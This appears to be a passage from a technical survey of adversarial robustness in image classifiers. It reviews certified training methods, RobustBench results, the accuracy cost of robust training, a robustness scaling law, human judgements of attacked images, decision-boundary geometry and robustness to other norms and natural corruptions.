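Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023), in *Adaptive Certified Training*, use intervals to find each image's certified radius. The IBP lower bound on the logit gap never rises as the budget grows, so a standard root-finding routine can find the budget at which the bound reaches zero, usually in two to four iterations. In the example, the bound is 0.6 − 6ε, so the radius is 0.1. The radius is capped at a preset maximum and is zero for misclassified images.

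The gradient has the same form as the exact gradient of the margin:

∇θ(certified radius) = ∇θ(lower bound) / (the rate at which the lower bound falls as ε grows)

In the example, an update that raises the bound by 0.06 therefore adds 0.06/6 = 0.01 to the radius. The method, ACERT, lowers the cross-entropy of the worst-case logits at the certified radius. This gives a suitable update direction for a single image but leaves out this division, so ACERT, like MMA, doesn't weight the images in a batch as the gradient of the average radius would.

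Nurlanov and colleagues compared ACERT with IBP on CIFAR-10, with radii capped at 8.8/255. They certified every network with intervals alone.

| Training | Clean | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| IBP loss only | 48.94% | 3.63/255 |
| IBP with 80% weight on the clean loss | 62.84% | 3.58/255 |
| ACERT loss only | 62.21% | 3.68/255 |
| ACERT with 25% weight on the clean loss | 64.63% | 3.63/255 |

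With 25% weight on the clean loss, ACERT had almost 16 points more clean accuracy than plain IBP at the same average radius. It gained only about two points over IBP with a well-chosen weight on the clean loss. The advantage was larger at high clean accuracy. At 75% clean accuracy, ACERT's average radius was about 1.6/255 and IBP's was about 0.8/255. On Tiny-ImageNet, with a maximum of 1/255, ACERT improved on the tuned IBP baseline in both clean accuracy (32.66% against 30.67%) and average radius. Each training step took about 3.3 times as long as with IBP. Branch-and-bound might change the ranking, since it helps most with networks whose intervals are loose.

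### How much of the progress is tuning?

Tuning the baseline matters in other comparisons too. Mao and colleagues implemented the main methods in one program, corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, and tuned each method systematically. On MNIST at 0.3, the published certified accuracy was 93.10% for IBP and 93.62% for the best later methods. After tuning, IBP reached 93.80%, higher than any published figure for its successors, and the best later method reached 93.95%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP came within 0.13 points of the best method.

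In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tried 300 combinations of settings for each method on each benchmark and kept those that no other combination beat on both clean and certified accuracy. CROWN-IBP improved the most on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Its certified accuracy rose from the 57.11% that Mao and colleagues had measured to 60.94%, and its clean accuracy rose by almost nine points. Much of the improvement for the older methods came from giving the clean loss more weight for longer, a step that later work had dropped as unnecessary.

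The table shows certified accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets. The first four rows show Kaulen and colleagues' results for the settings with the highest certified accuracy. The last two rows show the results reported by De Palma and by Melis and colleagues.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 55.99% (69.18%) | 35.35% (50.98%) | 21.60% (32.12%) |
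| CROWN-IBP | 60.94% (76.33%) | 34.41% (52.47%) | 22.20% (30.82%) |
| SABR | 64.44% (80.15%) | 34.96% (54.93%) | 28.86% (40.61%) |
| MTL-IBP | 64.54% (79.87%) | 35.27% (54.18%) | 30.67% (39.75%) |
| CC-Dist | 64.60% (81.55%) | 35.52% (55.13%) | 27.88% (43.78%) |
| AD-CERT | 65.08% (79.21%) | 35.84% (53.69%) | 28.19% (40.06%) |

At small perturbation budgets, mixed losses reach about nine points higher certified accuracy than well-tuned IBP on both CIFAR-10 (at 2/255) and Tiny-ImageNet, and their clean accuracy is also much higher. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all six methods are within 1.5 points of each other in certified accuracy, and the newer ones have only about three to four points more clean accuracy than IBP. SortNet, a network with a built-in sensitivity limit in ℓ∞, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255.

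AD-CERT has the best CIFAR-10 results in the table, but it leads MTL-IBP by less than 0.6 points. Kaulen and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points when they repeated training with different random seeds. On Tiny-ImageNet, the older MTL-IBP is about 2.5 points ahead after tuning, and the two methods with teachers might also improve with similar tuning. Settings can matter more than the choice of method. When Melis and colleagues ran CC-Dist with AD-CERT's settings and teacher, its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.80%, almost five points below De Palma's figure.

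The methods also tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues compared six networks, each trained with a different method, on MNIST with perturbations of up to 0.3. All six lacked a certificate for the same 452 of the 10,000 test images. If the failures had been independent, there would have been practically no images that all six failed to certify.

Researchers in this area usually choose their settings using test accuracy, which weakens nearly all of these results. Kaulen and colleagues repeated their search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing settings. Every method then did worse on the test set at 2/255, as did nearly all the results at 8/255. Part of the drop may come from having fewer images to train on. The accuracies in the table probably somewhat overestimate accuracy on new images, but the certificates for individual test images still hold.

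## How robust are the best classifiers now, and what does it cost?

Networks tested only with attacks score much higher than networks with proofs. The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in ℓ∞ is about 40%. In April 2026, the network at the top of RobustBench had 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget, and 93.68% on clean images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe how they trained it. These are the best results on RobustBench for small images:

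| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 in ℓ∞ | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 in ℓ2 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 in ℓ∞ | 75.22% | 42.66% |

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports an ImageNet network with 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack for perturbations of up to 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record. That network is not among the 30 ImageNet models that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) took from RobustBench. The best of the 30 had 78.80% accuracy on clean images and 62.12% under AutoAttack.

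That 62.12% is probably too high, because the network uses MeanSparse, an operation that removes small variations in a trained network's internal values. Adding MeanSparse to the CIFAR-10 record network appeared to raise its robust accuracy to 75.28%. A further attack, which replaced the operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, lowered this to 73.10%, slightly below the network's robust accuracy without MeanSparse. RobustBench similarly lowered the MeanSparse result on CIFAR-100 from 44.78% to 42.25%.

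### Data, size and objective

Mądry and colleagues' network scores 44.04% on the same CIFAR-10 test, so the record has risen by almost 30 points. The best listed network trained without generated or extra real images scores 58.09%. So roughly half of the rise came from better network designs, losses and training details, and the rest came from networks that also trained on more images.

Most of those images now come from generative models. RobustBench has results for one large design, WideResNet-70-16, with different amounts of generated data:

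| Generated images | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million, from a better generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The training recipes also changed between these networks, so the images may not explain the whole gain. But the last two rows suggest that image quality matters as well as quantity, since there was a gain of 4.6 points with half as many images.

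Larger networks also improve robust accuracy. One 2021 project trained networks of three sizes with the same 100 million generated images. Robust accuracy was 58.50% for an 18-layer network, 63.38% for WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% for WideResNet-70-16, which has about seven times as many parameters as WideResNet-28-10. Without generated images, a different method gained only 1.35 points from a similar increase in size.

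New training objectives have added much less. With WideResNet-28-10 and 20 million generated images, a newer loss reached 67.73%, compared with 67.31% for the older one. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) reports a somewhat larger effect on CIFAR-100. It kept the network and training procedure of an earlier TRADES result and changed only the loss, which raised robust accuracy by 1.12 points and clean accuracy by 2.54. DyART's objective added 1.5 points to ordinary adversarial training in its inventors' comparison, while DyART with ten million generated images scores 63.89%, about 9 points more than DyART without them.

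The ImageNet record also came from scale. Wang and colleagues used PGD adversarial training but increased the network from the previous maximum of about 200 million parameters to a billion, and the training set from about a million images to more than a billion. Most of these images came from the web with captions instead of class labels, so the network learned to match each attacked image to its caption.

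Most of the training used pictures reduced to 112 by 112 pixels and a single attack step per picture to keep the computation manageable. A short final stage used full-sized pictures and three attack steps. In a test on a smaller network, reducing the pictures cut the computation by three quarters but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and accuracy under PGD by 2 points.

### The cost in clean accuracy

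Papers on robust training usually compare a new network with earlier robust ones, which hides how much accuracy networks lose when they are made robust. Bunzel compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary classifiers, including the best one on the same dataset, the best one published by the same year, and one with the same design, using its published accuracy.

The third comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of robust training, but Bunzel found exact matches for only 90 models and used related designs as proxies for another 94. The proxy accuracies seem to be wrong on CIFAR-100, where the most robust network's proxy is listed at 95.34%. That is the same proxy's accuracy on CIFAR-10, and it is far above the accuracy of the other matched networks on CIFAR-100. The last column of this table therefore uses only exact matches.

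| Dataset and norm | Mean clean accuracy of robust models | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap for the ten most robust | Gap to same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 87.5% | 12.0 points | 5.9 points | 7.9 points (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 91.8% | 7.7 points | 5.7 points | 4.0 points (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 66.6% | 29.5 points | 21.2 points | 14.0 points (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 73.1% | 17.9 points | 13.1 points | 8.5 points (30 models) |

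(The fourth column again compares with the best ordinary model.)

The loss of clean accuracy is largest on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it is smaller for the ℓ2 budget than for the ℓ∞ budget. These averages are rough, because they combine very different models. Four of the CIFAR-10 defences lose almost no clean accuracy, but stronger attacks have reduced their robust accuracy to below 2%. At the other extreme, a network trained with CROWN-IBP to have certificates is 54.8 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary model.

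Comparing robust and ordinary networks of exactly the same design is still not a controlled experiment. Their training recipes differed, and many of the robust networks were trained on generated images, while the ordinary ones were not. If those images would also have made an ordinary network more accurate, robust training lowers accuracy by more than the table suggests.

The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models has narrowed. On ImageNet, the average robust model was 25.0 points behind the best ordinary one in 2019 and 13.7 points behind in 2024. On CIFAR-10, the gap fell from 12.4 points in 2019 to 6.3 in 2023, then rose to 8.1 in 2024. The rise came from three of the ten models added that year, which were trained without generated images and had clean accuracies of only 85% to 87%. Without them, the gap would have been 5.8 points. No model on Bunzel's list is newer than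 2024, so the comparison can't show whether the gap has narrowed since.

Some systems recover clean accuracy by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. One of these, MixedNUTS (2024), reaches 95.19% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 1.5 points higher than the record network, but its robust accuracy is 69.71%, 4 points lower.

Adversarial training also takes far more computation than ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues count about three passes through the network for an ordinary update, one for the forward pass and the equivalent of two for the backward pass. Adversarial training with ten PGD steps takes 21 passes to find the perturbation and six to compute the TRADES loss and update the parameters. The total is 27 passes, nine times as many as for an ordinary update, and this doesn't include the extra computation for larger networks and additional images.

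### A scaling law with a ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more scale would eventually solve the CIFAR-10 problem. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images from seven versions of image generators. They measured each generator's quality by its FID, a score for how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones. A perfect generator scores zero. Their main fitted law is

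loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 × (1 + FID)^(−0.28) / D^0.23 + 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The loss is the TRADES loss on the test set. A straight line then converts it to accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

The first term of the law shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. The third doesn't depend on either. Better images lower the third term and raise the second, so the best achievable result improves, but reaching it depends more on adding images.

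The record network has roughly 365 million parameters and was trained on 500 million images with an FID of about 1.7. For these values the three terms are 0.06, 0.07 and 0.56, which gives a predicted accuracy of about 74%. This is close to the 73.71% measured with AutoAttack. The comparison is inexact because AutoAttack usually leaves accuracy about a point lower than this PGD attack, and the record network also trained on some real images.

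The example shows why scale alone can't raise accuracy much further. Even an infinitely large network trained on unlimited images of this quality would still have a loss of 0.56 and an accuracy of about 84%. With perfect images, the loss would be 0.48 and the accuracy about 90%. Progress towards either limit is slow, because halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images.

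Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with perfect training images. That would take 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024 about 3,000 years. Training the record network took a little over 10²¹ operations.

The law implied that the previous record network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the computation used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same computation, scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger one.

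Its ceiling is less certain, because it extrapolates far beyond the largest networks in the experiments and assumes that the linear relation between loss and accuracy still holds there. A second form of the law, fitted to more of the data, has a loss floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which gives a ceiling of about 87% by the same relation. A different kind of network or training method could also follow a different law.

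### Attacked images that people misread

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer showed their original class. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with the 2,629 test images that their record network got wrong under AutoAttack. The network gets about 630 of these wrong even without an attack.

Three members of the research team labelled all the attacked images, then the clean versions. On average, they were right on about 64% of the attacked images, 25 percentage points less than on the clean versions. GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, was right on 44% of the attacked images.

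Assuming the people would have labelled all the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues note that this is close to the maximum predicted by the law with perfect images.

An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, just over 7% of the test set. In 39% of these, most labellers chose the same wrong class as the network. For instance, one picture of a horse now looked like a different animal. The other invalid images showed no clear object of the original class.

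Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the network is still about 17 points behind.

Three people from the same team are a very small sample, and 32-by-32 pictures are hard to label even without an attack. The study does show that a budget of 8/255 can change what people see, at least when the attack targets a very robust network. It doesn't measure how robust people are, because the attacks were designed to fool the network. The close match between 90.46% and the ceiling doesn't confirm either figure, because the second form of the law puts the ceiling several points lower.

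Despite the shared mistakes, other evidence suggests that robust networks do not generally see as people do. Hoak, Li and McDaniel compared 144 models on 105 measures that included agreement with human vision and found only a weak overall link between average agreement and robustness to AutoAttack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) studied four ImageNet classifiers trained at 4/255 and 17 others from RobustBench, and concluded that a robust classifier need not categorize images as people do.

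### Since 2024

The CIFAR-10 record has not changed. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists Bartoldson and colleagues' network first. The scaling law predicts slow progress, since each further point requires a large increase in computation. But the record could also have stood because few groups have been willing to use that much computation on a dataset of small images.

Some recent work tries instead to reduce the computation that robust training needs. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) adds a safeguard to a fast training method that otherwise collapsed in about half of its runs. With the safeguard, all four runs succeeded, and an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.46 points above the strongest earlier fast method. Under a second set of strong attacks, it came within 0.1 points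 of a network trained in the usual way, with several attack steps.

### When a larger margin is a mistake

A margin can be too large, because a classifier should change its answer when the object in the picture changes. Every method in the earlier sections aims for a larger margin, at least up to some limit. If a small perturbation turns an image of one class into an image of another and the classifier keeps the old label, the result is an invariance-based adversarial example. It exploits the classifier's lack of sensitivity to the pixels, rather than the excess sensitivity that ordinary adversarial examples exploit.

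Suppose a handwritten 7 differs from a 1 only by a short bar of nine white pixels. Erasing the bar changes nine values from 1 to 0, which is an ℓ2 perturbation of length 3. A classifier with a certified radius of 3.5 around the 7 must still call the new picture a 7. Any reader would call it a 1, so the certificate is correct but guarantees a mistake.

Robustness and accuracy inevitably conflict when the allowed perturbation is large enough. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can have margins above 0.5 on pictures from two different classes. For smaller perturbations, the conflict depends on the picture, because some pictures are much closer than others to a real change of class. The best margin for each picture is the distance at which its true class changes. A larger margin is harmful because the classifier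 would keep the old label after the true class had changed.

Standard tests can't detect this error, and can even reward it, because they score every attacked image by its original label. In Bartoldson and colleagues' study, the record network changed its label on about 280 images whose class had also changed for most of the human judges. The benchmark counts each of these as a failure, but would have counted it as a success if the network had kept the original label.

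Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, argue that the usual budgets have grown well past the point where changes are imperceptible. Their own method targets perturbations of up to about 2% of the image's ℓ2 length. Within that range, on MNIST, it matched adversarial training with three PGD steps at slightly lower cost, but it fell behind at larger budgets. (They use "invariance adversarial examples" for something else, namely rotations and similar changes that should leave the class alone.)

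### Length and direction

The margin is the distance to the decision boundary in the worst direction only. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the distance in other directions. For each of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label. They then repeatedly searched for the shortest one at right angles to all the previous ones, for up to 50 directions. They also measured the distance along 100 random mixtures of these directions.

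The distance from an image to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly with each added direction, and it usually stayed short between those directions. The boundary's close points were therefore generally not confined to a few narrow spikes, and an attacker who misses the best direction still has many others that are nearly as good.

It also means that the boundary must curve around the image. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the search would find at most nine directions if the boundaries with the nine rival classes were all flat, because any further direction would run parallel to every boundary.

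Direction still matters a great deal outside these 50 directions, which are a small part of a 3,072-dimensional space. The boundary curved more within them than in random directions. Johnson and Rim found a similar contrast on MNIST. They computed a small set of sensitive directions from the network's weights and which of its units were active. Removing those directions from a set of perturbations cut the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.42%.

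One image can be easier to attack than another with the same margin. An imprecise attack may succeed if the boundary is close in 50 directions, but only a precise attack succeeds if it is close in just one. Training that uses only the nearest boundary point treats the two images alike.

Adversarial training does more than that in practice. In Paiton and colleagues' measurements, it moved the boundary farther away across the whole set of directions and made it flatter. Perturbations became visible at around the 20th direction for the adversarially trained network and beyond the 50th for the ordinary one. These distances are upper bounds, as with any attack. Paiton and colleagues also had to leave out random mixtures that reached the boundary only outside the allowed pixel range, up to 60% of the mixtures for the ordinary network.

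### Other norms

A large margin in one norm guarantees little in another. A perturbation with an ℓ2 length of r can't change any pixel value by more than r, so a network that is safe within 8/255 in ℓ∞ is also safe within 8/255 in ℓ2, but that is about 0.03, far below the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Conversely, safety within 0.5 in ℓ2 guarantees safety only within about 2.3/255 in ℓ∞ for a CIFAR-10 image.

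Networks often do better than these guarantees. Wang and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks only against ℓ∞ perturbations, then attacked them with an ℓ2 budget of 2 and an ℓ1 budget of 75. Robust accuracy was about 14 points higher in ℓ2 and 13 in ℓ1 than for the best earlier networks trained for ℓ∞. The 4/255 training budget guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.016, so the networks learned nearly all of this protection although their training didn't require it.

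An attacker who can choose the norm is harder to resist, because an image then counts as safe only if it survives every kind of attack. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 models. The exact figure deserves little weight, because the paper is a single-author preprint that also promotes the author's own testing software. The finding agrees with an earlier benchmark by Dai and colleagues, which Talluri describes. They tested 16 models with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, and worst-case accuracy was below random guessing.

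### Natural corruptions

Blur, noise, fog and similar defects aren't chosen to move an image to the nearest boundary point, so the margin is a poor guide to how well a network handles them. For example, Croce and colleagues tested networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest level of simulated fog. An ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three networks with ℓ∞ adversarial training classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly.

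Fog mostly changes broad areas of light and dark. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from images mainly in directions of fine texture, which may explain why it doesn't help with fog. However, Croce and colleagues say that adversarial training improves average accuracy across all the corruptions in the same collection.

Other methods do better on corruptions. The two leading entries on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 corruption list both have 92.78% accuracy on corrupted images and above 96% on clean ones. One is an ensemble of networks with 95% of their weights removed, and the other combines altered training images, added noise and training for stable outputs.

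Scale also helps with this kind of robustness. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tested models on random perturbations, masks, inserted objects, corruptions and changes of artistic style. On average, a tenfold increase in model size lowered the rate of successful attacks by about 13.4%, and a tenfold increase in training data lowered it by about 3.2%. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far more images. Adversarial fine-tuning helped with changes in structure but not in colour.

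### Why keep a fixed norm?

RobustBench defends the usual norms on the grounds that training for robustness under them has other benefits. For example, robust networks can be better starting points for learning new tasks, and their behaviour can be easier to interpret. These are reasons to train robust networks, but they don't address the complaint that the norms are a poor measure of what people see.

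A better reply is that anyone can check whether a perturbation obeys a norm bound. Arithmetic shows whether it stays within 8/255, whereas deciding whether a picture still shows a horse takes human judgement. Fort could find the mistake in the first re-test of Ensemble Everything Everywhere because the re-test's perturbations were measurably larger than the rules allowed. The guarantees in the last three sections also need a precisely defined set of perturbations. Nobody has a comparable definition of "every change that leaves the horse recognisable", so nobody can prove that a network is safe against all such changes.

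Bartoldson and colleagues propose keeping the norm but removing the attacked images that people judge invalid. This gives a fairer score, but the invalid images depend on the network under attack, so people would have to judge the images again for each new network. A smaller budget would also reduce the number of invalid images, without needing human judges. It would make the test easier, but closer to the original question of whether a change too small to notice can fool the classifier.
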